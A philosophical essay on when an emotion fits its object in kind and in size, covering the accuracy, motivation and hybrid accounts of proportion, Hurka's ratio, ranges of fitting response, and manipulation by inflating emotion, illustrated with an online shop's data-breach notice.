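# Proportion in aroused emotion: when an emotional appeal is the right kind but the wrong size

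## What it means for an emotion to fit in kind and in size

An emotion is proportionate when its strength matches what it is about. Sadness is a reasonable response to chipping a nice cup, but a week of mourning is far too much. Philosophers treat proportion as one part of *fit*, which concerns whether a thing merits the emotion somebody feels towards it. The other part is kind, which concerns whether that was the right emotion to have at all. Everyday criticism doesn't distinguish the two: "There was nothing to be afraid of" is a complaint about kind, while "it wasn't *that* embarrassing" is a complaint about size. Size matters a good deal in persuasion, because a speaker can pick the right emotion for the facts and still push it much further than the facts support.

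### Episodes, objects and fit

*Foundations of Emotion*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes emotions as typically felt experiences that often involve strong motivations and that arise from things of concern to a person, such as dangers. "Beth feels guilty about hurting Sue" may mean that Beth feels guilty right now, or that she tends to feel guilty whenever she thinks of Sue. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, calls the first an emotional episode and the second an emotional disposition. Questions about proportion mostly concern episodes, since an episode has a particular strength at a particular time.

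An episode of emotion usually has several parts. Mason borrows a list from the philosopher Christine Tappolet that includes information about what the emotion is about, an appraisal of it, bodily changes, facial expression, feelings, shifts of attention and a pull towards some action. Psychologists often describe emotions more coarsely, on two scales. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and *arousal* is the degree of bodily and mental activation. Terror and elation are at opposite ends of the valence scale, but both are high in arousal. *Intensity* is broader than arousal, since a widower who can barely get out of bed may show very little activation and still be in intense grief.

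An emotion's *object* is the thing it is about, such as the dog one fears or the insult one resents. Fit is a relation between an emotion and its object. In *The Fittingness of Emotions*, Naar starts with simple cases. Sarah's anger at Tom's remark is appropriate because the remark was insulting, while Wasir's fear of a dog is inappropriate because the dog poses no threat to him. English has adjectives for many objects that merit an emotion, such as "shameful", "admirable" and "contemptible". It has none for resentment, so Mason suggests coining "resentment-worthy".

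Philosophers disagree about what sort of relation fit is. Many model it on truth. On their view, fear represents the dog as dangerous, and the fear fits if the dog is dangerous. Naar thinks this model is wrong. To call someone worthy of admiration is to claim that what she has done is a reason to admire her, whereas the reason to believe a true proposition is the evidence for it, not its truth by itself. Both sides give the same verdict on Wasir and the dog.

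Fit also differs from justification. Naar cites an example from Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni in which a man is elated because he has heard that his wife is in good health. His elation fits because she is in fact healthy, but it is unjustified because his informant is unreliable.

Conversely, an emotion can have good grounds and still be too strong. Suppose an intruder copies a file of customers' email addresses, and nothing else, from an online shop, and the shop notifies every customer of the breach. Some worry fits, because strangers can now send these customers junk mail or fraudulent messages that appear to come from the shop. (Fear doesn't require physical danger. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, the philosopher Justin D'Arms points out that people can be very afraid that a cybercriminal has got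 into their bank account.) Now suppose one customer hears about the breach from a normally reliable friend, who misremembers the notice and tells her that passwords were stolen too. Her alarm has good grounds, but it is greater than the actual breach merits.

### Fit, morality and usefulness

Whether an emotion fits is a separate question from whether it would be good to feel it. Mason gives the example of a demon who credibly threatens to torture you unless you admire something that isn't admirable. You would be better off admiring it, but that wouldn't make it admirable. D'Arms gave Scarantino some more ordinary cases. If someone makes a cutting joke at your friend's expense, you may think a good friend should be angry rather than amused, but that doesn't affect whether the joke is funny. If you have to clean a disfiguring wound on a young soldier, it would be better for his sake not to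 feel disgust, but the wound is just as disgusting whether you feel it or not.

D'Arms and Jacobson's "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), which Yao (2023) describes as canonical in *The good fit*, named the mistake of arguing that an emotion doesn't fit its object because feeling it would be morally bad. Their examples mostly concern the kind of emotion, but one concerns the amount. A recently widowed parent may have a moral reason to grieve less than the death merits, because so much grief could harm the children, but that reason doesn't make the death any less of a loss.

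Practical advice about an emotion also doesn't show whether the emotion is proportionate. Yao mentions the familiar "Don't be sad, it doesn't help the situation", which may be sound advice but is no evidence that the sadness was too large. Similarly, a campaigner who believes the public will act only if terrified has a practical reason to terrify people, but would need a different argument to show that terror is proportionate.

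Yao accepts the distinction where the moral demand comes from consequences or duties, but she objects to extending it to the older idea that the fitting emotion is the one a virtuous person would feel. That idea goes back to Aristotle. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he held that a virtuous agent must feel emotions that fit their objects. He defined anger as a desire for revenge, accompanied by pain, over a real or imagined slight. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he praises the person who gets angry at the right things and to the right degree, which covers both kind and size.

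D'Arms and Jacobson reply with the example of a warrior facing a battle he must not lose. Fear fits his situation, but it would not help him fight, and on an Aristotelian ideal of harmony between feeling and action, the best warrior is unafraid. A virtuous warrior would therefore feel less fear than fits. Yao holds that feeling accurately is both a moral and an intellectual achievement, since nobody comes to feel the right way without also seeing, and being devoted to, the right things.

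The two views differ less about size than they seem to. Yao's view does not imply that the widowed parent's loss is any smaller because grieving has bad effects. The views do differ over a common test, which asks how angry a decent and clear-sighted person would be. If Yao is right, this is a legitimate way to find out how much anger fits, whereas D'Arms and Jacobson would have to treat it as a rough guide at best.

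### Shape and size

D'Arms and Jacobson call the two ways of fitting *shape* and *size*, and illustrate them with envy. Envy presents a rival as having something good that you lack. If the rival has no such thing, the envy has the wrong shape. If his garden is slightly better than yours, envy has the right shape, but consuming envy would be the wrong size because the difference is so small.

Mason states the requirement more exactly. An emotion E of strength S fits only if

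- its object merits E, and
- the degree to which the object merits E is proportional to S.

Too little counts as a failure just as much as too much. Mason's Josephine feels only slightly ashamed of something very shameful, and Mike strongly admires someone who is only a little admirable. Each has the right emotion for the object, and neither emotion fits. (Philosophers dispute which aspects of an emotion "strength" should measure, and the fitting strength may be a range rather than a point.)

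An emotion's kind and size can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. A story from *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) can illustrate all four if it is extended slightly. Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic, and Mary has to cancel through no fault of her own. Some sadness or regret is appropriate, but anger at Mary isn't.

| | Strength in line with a lost picnic | Strength out of line with it |
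|---|---|---|
| **Right kind** | Peter is a little sad that the picnic is off | Peter is desolate for a week |
| **Wrong kind** | Peter is mildly angry with Mary | Peter is furious with Mary |

The bottom left cell is slightly odd because if Mary did nothing wrong, the fitting amount of anger is zero, and even mild anger fails on Mason's formula. "Right size" here has to mean, more loosely, that Peter's reaction is about as strong as the one he should have had. This looser sense is useful because it distinguishes two errors that need different corrections. The mildly angry Peter needs to learn that Mary had no choice, while the desolate Peter has the facts right and needs some perspective. A customer who reads the shop's notice correctly and then lies awake for three nights is in the same position as the desolate Peter.

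The distinction between fitting in kind and fitting in size also blurs for some emotions, especially fear. D'Arms observed to Scarantino that you can choke on a cherry, but it would trivialize the word to call eating cherries dangerous. A danger has to be likely enough and bad enough, so whether fear is the right kind of emotion already depends on a threshold of amount. D'Arms imagines a rational alien without emotions who fully understands harms and probabilities but can't see why humans draw a line at some point on the scale. His answer is that calling something dangerous is a way of saying that it merits fear. If so, two people could agree on every probability in a case and still disagree about whether it merits a small fear or none.

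### Why size matters to manipulation

Noggle describes a manipulator as someone who operates another person's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own standards. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant. Desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate to the situation and make things stand out in proportion to how much they matter. On this view, to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from where these standards would put it. When Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her over the picnic, he manipulates Peter by trying to arouse the wrong kind of emotion.

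A manipulator can also arouse the right emotion in the wrong size. Noggle considers Smith, who makes Jones very angry about something. To know whether Smith has manipulated Jones, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his words to affect that anger. Smith may be manipulating Jones even if anger is the right emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) likewise describes guilt trips as producing "inappropriate or excessive guilt", and "excessive" covers people who really do have something to feel guilty about. Such manipulation is probably harder for its target to notice, because if Jones asks himself whether he has anything to be angry about, he will find that he does. Similarly, if the shop sold a security subscription, it could write a notice in which every sentence was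 true but which was meant to leave customers as frightened as if their passwords had been stolen.

Raising an emotion isn't necessarily suspect. Noggle gives the example of a person who describes starving children vividly so that the listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering the weight it deserves. A manipulator might use the same technique, but this speaker is trying to bring a feeling that was too weak up to its proper strength, and Noggle counts this as a sort of counselling. So one can't identify manipulation by techniques such as vivid description without some view about how much emotion the object warrants. *Inflation* is a useful word for raising an emotion above that level, and *deflation* for lowering it below.

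An emotion can also be the right kind and size and still be used to manipulate someone. In Noggle's example, Jill is understandably anxious about layoffs at work. Her partner Jack brings up the layoffs while they are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that her anxiety will make her give in. Her anxiety may suit her job prospects, but it has nothing to do with the holidays, and Jack is relying on it to distract her from the considerations that matter to that decision.

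The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this account of manipulation among "trickery" views. It points out that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail all look manipulative, though they don't obviously leave the target with a faulty belief or an unfitting emotion. Some philosophers therefore count certain kinds of pressure as manipulation too. This is a fair objection to the account as a complete definition, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim that somebody who deliberately makes an emotion too large is manipulating.

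Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether an emotional appeal is manipulative. Noggle uses the influencer's own standard, by analogy with lying, since a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't a liar. Others, including Jason Hanna, hold that it depends on whether the resulting state of mind is in fact faulty. Suppose the employee who drafts the shop's notice honestly believes that a leaked email address is a catastrophe, and frightens everyone. On Noggle's view she hasn't manipulated anyone, though on Hanna's she may have. Either way, the customers' fear is too strong for the breach, and we can establish that without knowing what she had in mind.

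## Which parts of an emotion must be in proportion

On Mason's formula, the strength of an emotion must be proportional to how much its object merits it. But "strength" could refer to several things. A frightened woman's heart may pound, she may be unable to think about anything else, she may badly want to get away, and she may take the danger to be severe. These usually rise together, but when they don't, we need to know which to compare with the danger. Mason uses "strength" as a placeholder for whichever aspects of an emotion bear on its proportionality, and then argues about which those are.

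### How the parts vary

Sonnemans and Frijda, in *The structure of subjective emotional intensity* (1994), asked whether the intensity people feel is a single quantity. They gathered 222 instances of emotion. For each one, the person who had felt it filled in a questionnaire and drew a diagram of how the emotion had developed over time. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together, and found six groups:

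- how long the emotion lasted, and how long it took to start and to peak
- the bodily changes people noticed, and how passive they felt
- how much they recalled and relived the emotion afterwards
- how strong and drastic their urge to act was, and how drastically they did act
- changes in their beliefs and in their long-term behaviour
- overall felt intensity

Most of the more specific groups correlated only moderately with overall felt intensity. So an emotion that feels strong tends to come with a strong urge to act, but one can't safely infer either from the other. The bodily changes are those people noticed in themselves, and may differ from what an instrument would have recorded. None of the six groups covers attention or how serious the person thought the matter was. The case for separating those two from the rest depends mostly on philosophers' examples.

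In *The determinants of subjective emotional intensity* (1995), 37 college students reported an emotion each week for six weeks and answered questions about it. Intensity correlated with how they appraised the event, how they regulated the emotion and how they were generally disposed to respond, but it correlated most with their concerns, meaning how strongly they cared about what was at stake and how relevant the event was to it. The sample was small and correlations don't establish causes, but the result suggests one reason why two people who judge an event alike might react to it with different intensity.

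### Accurate representation

Philosophers who model fit on truth can explain an emotion's size in the same way as its kind. On their accuracy account, an overreaction represents the object as more dangerous, shameful or admirable than it is, and an underreaction represents it as less so. Mason grants that the account is attractive, since fit is rather obscure and we understand accuracy fairly well. If the account is correct, the only part of an emotion that must be in proportion is the seriousness it attributes to its object.

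In *True Blame*, Clarke and Rawling test this account on resentment, indignation and guilt. Philosophers who hold it usually say that these emotions contain certain thoughts. For example, if I resent you, my resentment might include the thoughts that you showed me too little good will and that you could have done better. My resentment fits if those thoughts are true.

Suppose Sue and Tim's neighbour Al wakes them both early on a Saturday by clearing his driveway with a leaf blower. Sue is angry, and marches next door to tell him off. Tim is annoyed, and resolves not to invite Al to his next poker game. They may agree completely about how serious the offence was, how much disrespect Al showed and what he deserves. Perhaps they just have different temperaments. Their blame then involves the same thoughts but different feelings and motivations.

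Clarke and Rawling concede that this example isn't decisive, because one could say that Sue blames Al *differently* from Tim rather than more severely. They put more weight on a case from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch. A ten-year-old called Megan lets her ball roll into Mr Anderson's flowerbed. It does no damage, but he berates her until she leaves in tears. Thirty years later she still resents him, but only very slightly. She may still think that he behaved just as badly as she thought at the time, and that he deserves to feel just as guilty. Her resentment has shrunk because she feels it less strongly and it motivates her less.

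The difficulty doesn't depend on how much resentment would fit at forty. A second Megan could have held a grudge and still resent Anderson as fiercely as she did at ten, while having exactly the same thoughts as the first Megan about what he did. If those thoughts are true, the accuracy account implies that both women's resentment fits. Even if a range of strengths can fit, the range would have to stretch from barely perceptible to furious, which would hardly be a requirement of proportion.

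Resentment might contain a further thought that changes when its intensity does. Douglas Portmore proposes that the intensity of blame depends on how much guilt, regret and remorse it represents the wrongdoer as deserving to suffer. But even if Megan's resentment weakens, she may still think that Anderson deserves the same pained admission of fault. Gideon Rosen holds that blame includes a desire for payback and the thought that the wrongdoer deserves whatever one wants him to suffer. Clarke and Rawling answer that this thought concerns what one wants, not how strongly one wants it. Megan could come to want Anderson's apology much less without wanting a smaller apology.

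Another candidate is a thought about how important the offence is in one's own life. If that means how much one cares about it, then a man who cares enormously about a trivial slight would have an accurate and therefore fitting rage. If it means how important the offence really is in one's life, then fitting blame would be rare, because people can rarely judge this correctly. Importance in one's own life also seems to be the wrong measure, since severe blame fits a foreign prince who had a journalist murdered years ago, even if the murder makes no difference to the blamer's life. Resentment might instead include the thought that this very resentment, at its present strength, is fitting. That thought would be true in just the right cases, but only because it presupposes the notion of fit that the account was supposed to explain. Clarke and Rawling don't claim to have ruled out every possible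 addition, but I don't see an obvious one left, and it now seems to be up to the account's defenders to find one.

Mason makes the same objection using examples of fear and guilt. Tony's fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous, but his attention is fixed on it and he has a very strong urge to get to safety. Beatrice's guilt accurately represents what she did as a very grave offence, but she has only a weak urge to make amends. Tony seems to be overreacting and Beatrice underreacting, although neither has misjudged anything.

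A defender could say that an emotion just *is* a representation, so Tony's fear is the right size and merely causes too much attention and too strong an urge. Mason replies that we don't usually talk about emotions this way. Suppose Sophie commits a small faux pas, keeps thinking about it and declares she can never show her face there again. A friend who tells her it wasn't *that* embarrassing is criticizing, among other things, how much she dwells on it and how badly she wants to hide. This is good evidence about what people mean by an overreaction, though perhaps weaker evidence about what an emotion is. The defender can also still accept that Tony's attention and urge are out of proportion to the danger.

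### Appraisal by the whole emotion

D'Arms and Jacobson offer a way to keep the link between size and appraisal. As Mason reports their view in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), the appraisal is the whole syndrome of feeling, attention and motivation, not one part of it. Dread, fixed attention and an urge to escape together amount to taking something to be dangerous, and the stronger they are, the more dangerous one takes it to be. Tony's fear would then be inaccurate after all, because he is responding to the danger as a severe one, whatever he might say about it.

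D'Arms has suggested that defenders of the accuracy account could use this idea to deal with proportion, though he rejects that account himself. He and Jacobson don't explain fit by accuracy. They define danger as what merits fear, so saying that fear appraises its object correctly already relies on the idea of merit. Adding this idea to the accuracy account therefore improves its verdicts but makes it explain less.

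Mason's objection to the holistic view is that resentment fades. Someone who remembers a minor offence after ten years will probably feel less gripped by it and less inclined to do anything about it than she did at the time. On the holistic view, her resentment must now appraise the offence as less serious. Mason thinks this is often false, because she may see the seriousness of the offence just as clearly as before, and it simply doesn't exercise her as much. If so, the appraisal has to be a separate component that can stay fixed while attention and motivation decline. (Whether resentment *ought* to fade is a further question, and the objection doesn't depend on the answer.)

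D'Arms and Jacobson could reply to this objection that her considered judgement stays fixed while the appraisal in her resentment shrinks along with the resentment. Everyone in this debate accepts that judgement and emotion can diverge, as when somebody is afraid of a spider she knows to be harmless. Mason anticipates something like this reply, and says that her later resentment needn't *seem* to her to present the offence as smaller, which is evidence that it doesn't. I think that is some evidence, but not much, since people may find it hard to distinguish what their resentment presents from what they believe. The disagreement makes little difference to judging proportion, because both sides count attention and motivation towards the size of an emotion.

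### Reasons for the motivation

A different approach starts from what an emotion moves people to do, which Mason calls its goal. The goal of fear is to get to safety, the goal of guilt is to make amends, and the goal of resentment is to get the offender to feel guilty and put things right. Plenty of ordinary desires have goals too, but emotional motivation also has what the psychologist Nico Frijda called *control precedence*, meaning that it tends to take priority in controlling action, attention and thought. Mason distinguishes three elements of it.

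Emotional motivation prepares the body. In fear, the heart speeds up, blood flows to the large muscles, and the eyelids rise, which widens the field of vision. Emotional motivation also steers attention and thinking, so a guilty person thinks about what she did and how she might apologize or compensate for it. Finally, it interrupts whatever else a person is doing. A woman absorbed in a book will drop it when she notices a large dog bounding towards her, and other things won't easily interrupt her fear.

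On the motivation account, an emotion fits when the balance of reasons supports its motivation. Only reasons of the right kind count, namely those that bear on whether the object merits the emotion, which excludes threats such as the demon's. Suppose someone breaks an important promise in order to do a small amount of good. The broken promise is a reason for her to be motivated to make amends, and the good she did is a reason against. If the promise outweighs the good, some guilt fits, and the margin determines how much.

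One advantage of this account is that it explains in some detail what "strength" measures. Strength includes how powerfully the motivation drives action, what it is a motivation to do, how far it takes over attention and prepares the body, and how readily it interrupts other things. Bodily arousal may be the exception. Mason notes that one might not be able to have reasons for or against a racing heart, in which case it wouldn't count towards fit in its own right.

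Mason thinks the motivation account fails for the opposite reason to the accuracy account. Peter (a different Peter from the one in the picnic example) feels guilty about betraying Sonia. His urge to make amends, and the hold it has on his attention, match the seriousness of what he did, but his guilt represents the betrayal as less serious than it was. Mason concludes that Peter's guilt as a whole is disproportionate. Similarly, Daniel's resentment of James for lying to him may motivate Daniel exactly as much as it should but represent the lie as far worse than it was.

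I find Peter's case less convincing than Tony's. If Peter is as preoccupied and as eager to make amends as he should be, then the size of his guilt seems fine, and his mistake seems to be about the betrayal. Mason's verdict is more plausible if we imagine Sonia learning how Peter saw the betrayal. She might well complain that he didn't feel bad enough, however hard he was trying to make it up to her. But she might instead complain that he didn't understand, and it isn't clear that this is a complaint about proportion.

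The account also has trouble with emotions that don't motivate at all. Someone may admire a person who died long ago without being moved to act, and a reader may feel indignant at Severus Snape's cruelty to Harry Potter without wanting to hold Snape to account. These emotions can surely be fitting or unfitting, even though they involve no motivation that reasons could support. A defender might appeal to the motivation the person *would* have if the object were real or present. Mason thinks this is ad hoc, because the question is whether the actual emotion matches its object, not whether some other emotion would.

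### Requiring both

Mason therefore combines the two accounts, so that an emotion fits when it represents its object accurately *and* the balance of reasons of the right kind supports its motivation. Tony and Beatrice fail the motivational condition, and Peter and Daniel fail the representational one.

Mason adds a rule for emotions without motivation. If the lack of motivation is a defect, as when somebody could make amends for a real offence but feels no urge to, the emotion doesn't fit. Otherwise, as with indignation at a fictional character, fit depends on accuracy alone. The rule relies on our being able to recognize a defect, which seems manageable in these examples but may not be in harder ones, such as whether a newspaper reader should feel moved to do something about a famine abroad.

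An obvious objection is that the hybrid omits feeling. Guilt is supposed to hurt, and painless guilt would seem deficient even if it were accurate and led to an apology. Mason replies that most of an emotion's feeling comes from components the hybrid already includes. Part of the feeling of fear is the quickened heartbeat and breathing that prepare the body to act, and part of the pain of guilt may come from not yet having made amends. If this is right, the strength of a feeling is usually a reasonable guide to whether the emotion is proportionate, but it is not a separate requirement.

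Duration is harder to account for. The hybrid applies to single episodes, but a week of mourning for a chipped cup is presumably a series of episodes, each of which might be quite mild. Clarke and Rawling also distinguish how severe blame is from how often it comes to mind, though they allow that something may be wrong with blame that takes up too much of a person's life. Control precedence is a partial answer. If thoughts of the cup keep interrupting the mourner's work, her sadness keeps taking priority over things that matter more, and each interruption is slightly out of proportion.

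Mason's own example of fading resentment seems to me the most awkward case for the hybrid. The offence is as serious as it ever was, and the resentment still represents it accurately. The reasons that bear on how much resentment the offence merits don't seem to have changed either. So if strong motivation was in proportion at first, weak motivation ten years later looks like an underreaction, which many people would find hard to believe. Mason can avoid this result by allowing the passage of time, or what has happened since, to affect the reasons, but the hybrid itself doesn't explain how.

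### Decisive reasons to act

Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, also connects fit with reasons for action, but without making motivation part of the emotional experience. He draws on one reading of the Stoics, who held that a sudden crash may make even a sage turn pale, though the sage can refuse to accept the impression that there is something to fear. According to Kauppinen, an emotional experience has *directive* content, rather like a command. Fear of a loose gorilla directs you to get away to protect yourself. It also directs you to treat the gorilla's strength and apparent intentions as a "presumptively decisive" reason for doing so, meaning one to act on unless there are weighty reasons against it. If you accept the experience at face value, you become motivated to leave and believe the gorilla is dangerous.

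The emotion fits if its object really does give you such a reason, even if other considerations defeat that reason. For example, indignation at an oppressive regime fits because the regime's conduct gives people a presumptively decisive reason to protest, even if protesting would be too dangerous.

Kauppinen's view handles unmotivating emotions more neatly than Mason's, because it needs no separate rule for them. Somebody who reads about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti may be angry but not motivated to act, since there is nothing left to do. On Kauppinen's view, her anger still directs her against the enslavers, and what they did still gives her the reason, although too much time has passed for her to act on it.

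However, the account so far includes little about proportion. If something mildly dangerous gives Tony a presumptively decisive reason to move away, his fear passes the test whether it is slight or overwhelming. Kauppinen calls his condition "coarse-grained" and leaves the question of size for elsewhere, but he suggests that one might understand intensity through how highly an emotion ranks the action it calls for. On this suggestion, Tony's intense fear would rank getting away above nearly everything else he could be doing, and the actual danger doesn't justify ranking it so high. With that addition, Kauppinen's account would treat Tony much as the motivational half of Mason's hybrid does.

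### Accurate messages that inflate urgency

If attention and motivation count towards the size of an emotion, a message can make an emotion too large without giving anybody a false belief. Suppose the online shop's notice correctly explains in its first line that the intruder copied only email addresses, but the shop texts it to customers at two in the morning, resends it every few hours, and puts a red banner about the breach on every page of its website. One customer reads the notice and understands how bad the breach was, but still spends the evening checking her inbox when she had meant to help her son with his homework.

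She is in Tony's position. Everything in the notice is accurate, and the fault is in how much of her attention the breach has taken and how urgent it feels. This conclusion doesn't depend much on which account of fit is right. Her worry fails the motivational condition on Mason's hybrid account, and on D'Arms and Jacobson's view the worry as a whole treats the breach as worse than it is. Even someone who thinks emotions are only representations could say her worry has produced too much attention and too strong an urge to act. The conclusion also matches Noggle's standard for emotions, which already covers how much they make things stand out.

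However, some urgent language makes factual claims, at least by implication. "Act now" suggests that you will lose something by waiting, and a careful checker could ask whether you will. Repetition may also change what people believe, since a customer could reasonably infer that a shop wouldn't send six messages about something trivial. The philosophers' cases establish that urgency and belief can vary independently, and Sonnemans and Frijda's moderate correlations make it plausible that the parts of an emotion often do, but neither shows how often a real message inflates urgency without changing belief.

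To find out, one would have to ask readers separately how much harm they expect and what they have put off or been unable to stop thinking about since they read the message. The answers would also help decide what to do about it. A customer who wrongly believes that the intruder has her password needs a correction. Telling the customer with the inbox that her password is safe probably won't help much, because she already knows that. The shop would do better to stop texting her.

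## How much emotion an object warrants

Mason's formula leaves open how much emotion a particular object merits, and the simplest answer is strict matching. In *The Subtleties of Fit*, Achs and Na'aman consider this as the rule that something is surprising to degree D if and only if surprise of degree D fits it, and likewise for regret, envy and other emotions. In their example of a mismatch, Holly meets a colleague in exactly the same outfit and is so surprised that she falls off her seat and needs several minutes to recover.

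The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because surprise and surprisingness aren't measured in shared units. It isn't clear what it would mean for a coincidence to be surprising to degree 4, other than that it merits surprise of degree 4. One way around this is to compare objects with each other instead.

### Hurka's ratio

The philosopher Thomas Hurka took this route in his book *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). The passage that Pettigrove (2022) quotes in *What Virtue Adds to Value* holds that if x is n times as good as y, then loving x either more or less than n times as intensely as y is a defect. So for two goods,

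love of x ÷ love of y = value of x ÷ value of y = n

Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, uses ratios to describe how much emotion an object warrants. If you can give one person a small pleasure or another person a pleasure ten times as great, you should ideally want the greater pleasure ten times as much. Likewise, if one person is in mild pain and another is in pain five times as intense, the intense pain should distress you five times as much.

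Hurka asks which combinations of attitudes are morally good, rather than which emotions fit their objects. He treats selfishness as a gross disproportion between a person's concern for their own pleasure and their concern for other people's. But we can use his idea of proportion without the moral claim, and some philosophers of emotion hold a similar view. Pettigrove cites Tappolet, who holds that a greater loss goes with more intense sadness.

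The ratio determines how strong one response should be relative to another, but not how strong either should be. Distress of 2 and 10 satisfies it, but so does 0.2 and 1, or 20 and 100. A man who sobs over a paper cut would satisfy it too, if he were proportionally more distressed about everything worse. To call his sobbing an overreaction, we need some idea of how much distress a paper cut merits on its own.

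### The case for a range

An object may not warrant one exact amount of emotion. Achs and Na'aman quote an example from the philosopher Barry Maguire, in which rush-hour traffic in Los Angeles is light. A driver who notices this should be more than mildly pleased but less than ecstatic, and there are many ways to feel in between.

Achs and Na'aman add their own example, in which an American and an Englishman with identical tastes eat the same delicious meal and both think it is the best they have ever had. Given the cultural differences, Achs and Na'aman find it plausible that more delight is fitting for the American than for the Englishman, although the meal is equally delightful for both.

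This example is less clear than the traffic example, which concerns only what one driver feels. Achs and Na'aman count how a person expresses delight as part of its size, along with its intensity and duration. Someone could therefore reply that the two men should be equally delighted and that the Englishman merely has reason to express it more quietly.

Achs and Na'aman use such cases to argue against a more elaborate version of strict matching, which they call SPECIFICATION. It can be put like this:

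- **SPECIFICATION:** An object has value of type P, to degree D and in tone T, for person A at time t, if and only if it is fitting for A at t to respond with an attitude of type P, to the same degree and in the same tone.

("Tone" distinguishes, for example, romantic love from a parent's love.) They propose a much weaker connection in its place:

- **GENERALIZATION:** An object has value of type P, to some degree and in some tone, for someone at some time, if and only if a response of type P is fitting for someone, at some time, to some degree and in some tone.

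Under GENERALIZATION, if a dog is fearsome, then some fear of it is fitting. To determine whose fear is fitting, when, and how much, we have to look beyond the dog's fearsomeness.

Howard (2022), in *Forever fitting feelings*, defends the tighter connection. According to Achs and Na'aman, he thinks that being regrettable and being fitting to regret are equivalent, as being a bachelor and being an unmarried man are, and that he would no longer understand either idea if something could be one without the other. Achs and Na'aman reply that nobody can sensibly ask which unmarried men are bachelors, whereas one can sensibly ask who should regret a regrettable mistake, and for how long. This shows that the connection isn't obvious, but not that it fails, since people could also sensibly ask whether water is H₂O. As Achs and Na'aman recognize, an opponent can grant that the question is real and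 still answer it as Howard does, so their case depends on the examples.

GENERALIZATION is too weak as an account of proportion because it doesn't imply that Holly overreacted. A natural compromise is to say that each degree of value merits a *range* of responses, and that this range moves up as the value increases. This allows for Maguire's driver while still ruling out ecstasy. Howard could probably accept it too, by saying that to be delightful to a given degree just is to merit delight within a certain range.

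On a range view, several responses can all be exactly right. Hurka instead thinks there is an ideal ratio, but he tolerates small errors. He thinks somebody who cares only four times as much about a pain five times as bad falls slightly short of virtue but has no vice. Such shortfalls also make little difference to what people do. Hurka imagines a woman who cares 30 percent more about her own good than about other people's. She would mistakenly take nine units of good for herself over ten for somebody else, but she would give up seven so that the other person could have ten. On either view, small differences aren't worth quibbling over in practice.

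The edges of a range are vague, but some verdicts can still be certain. Suppose we rate worry from 0 (none) to 10 (panic) in the case of the online shop where an intruder copied customers' email addresses. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| What the intruder took | Clear underreaction | Unclear | Fits | Unclear | Clear overreaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses only | 0 | 1 | 2–5 | 6 | 7–10 |
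| Email addresses and passwords | 0–2 | 3 | 4–7 | 8 | 9–10 |

Two sensible people might never agree on whether a worry level of 6 is too much for the leaked email addresses, but they can agree that panic is too much and complete indifference is too little. A critic who accuses the shop of inflating its customers' fear therefore doesn't have to say exactly where the range of reasonable worry ends, but she does need a case well beyond it.

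### Comparisons and absolute levels

The breach with stolen passwords includes everything in the milder one and adds a further danger, so we can conclude that it merits more worry without knowing how much either merits or having units to measure worry. That makes this claim easier to defend than any number in the table.

Comparisons also avoid some disputes about how people differ. A customer's temperament and upbringing affect how worried she should be about each of the two breaches, so they largely cancel out when we compare the breaches, but not when we ask whether 5 is the right level for her.

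Comparing two responses can reveal a fault that checking each against its range would not. A customer might worry at 5 about the email addresses and at 4 about the passwords. Both figures are within range, but it is wrong to worry more about the lesser breach. Hurka's principle covers this case because it applies to combinations of attitudes as well as to single ones.

It is harder to say whether a friend's betrayal of a confidence is worse than a stranger's drunken punch, because neither offence includes the other and they are bad in different ways. Burgess (2024), in *Virtues and Values, Without Disproportion or Dysfunction*, objects that proportionality presupposes a monistic account of value, on which all value is ultimately of one sort. This is a serious problem for Hurka's ratio, which requires a measure of how many times better one thing is than another, but a lesser one for comparing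 two data breaches or two insults from the same person.

### What shifts the range

Some differences between people change an object's value for them. Achs and Na'aman mention Azalea, whose severe peanut allergy makes peanuts fearsome to her, though they aren't fearsome in general. This doesn't require a new theory of proportion, because peanuts are more dangerous to her.

Closeness can affect how much emotion a person has reason to feel without itself being the reason. When Rose reads in the newspaper that a stranger called Ivy has won an award, Ivy's achievement merits pride, but not from Rose. Ivy's mother could be very proud of it. Na'aman, in *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, calls facts about such relationships *background conditions*. If Helen dies, my reason to grieve is her death, not my love for her, but my love explains why her death gives me that reason. So two people can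 know all the same facts about Helen and still have reason to feel very different amounts of grief.

Temperament seems more likely to affect where a person's response falls within the range of fitting responses than to move the range itself, though it may move the edges a little. Pettigrove imagines two flatmates, similar in abilities and both virtuous, one of whom falls in love with philosophy and the other with engineering. Neither need have misjudged the worth of either subject. Similarly, Sue's anger at the neighbour with the leaf blower and Tim's milder annoyance might both fit. But if temperament could move the range without limit, nobody would ever overreact, since a man who flies into a rage at every slight could justify it by his temperament.

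In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin (2025) goes further, rejecting the accuracy account of fit and treating emotions as ways people express their cares and commitments. Whether an emotion fits then depends on the person's whole "evaluative orientation". The enraged man may still be open to criticism, because he presumably cares about other things too, such as his friendships and his job, and his rage may be far out of line with those. The same criticism applies to the customer who spends the evening checking her inbox if helping her son with his homework matters more to her. It is less clear what grounds the view gives for criticizing somebody whose cares are consistently disproportionate.

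### Whether grief and anger fittingly fade

A woman's brother dies. Four years later she still loves him and the loss is as great as ever, but she grieves much less. Most people would not think she is making a mistake.

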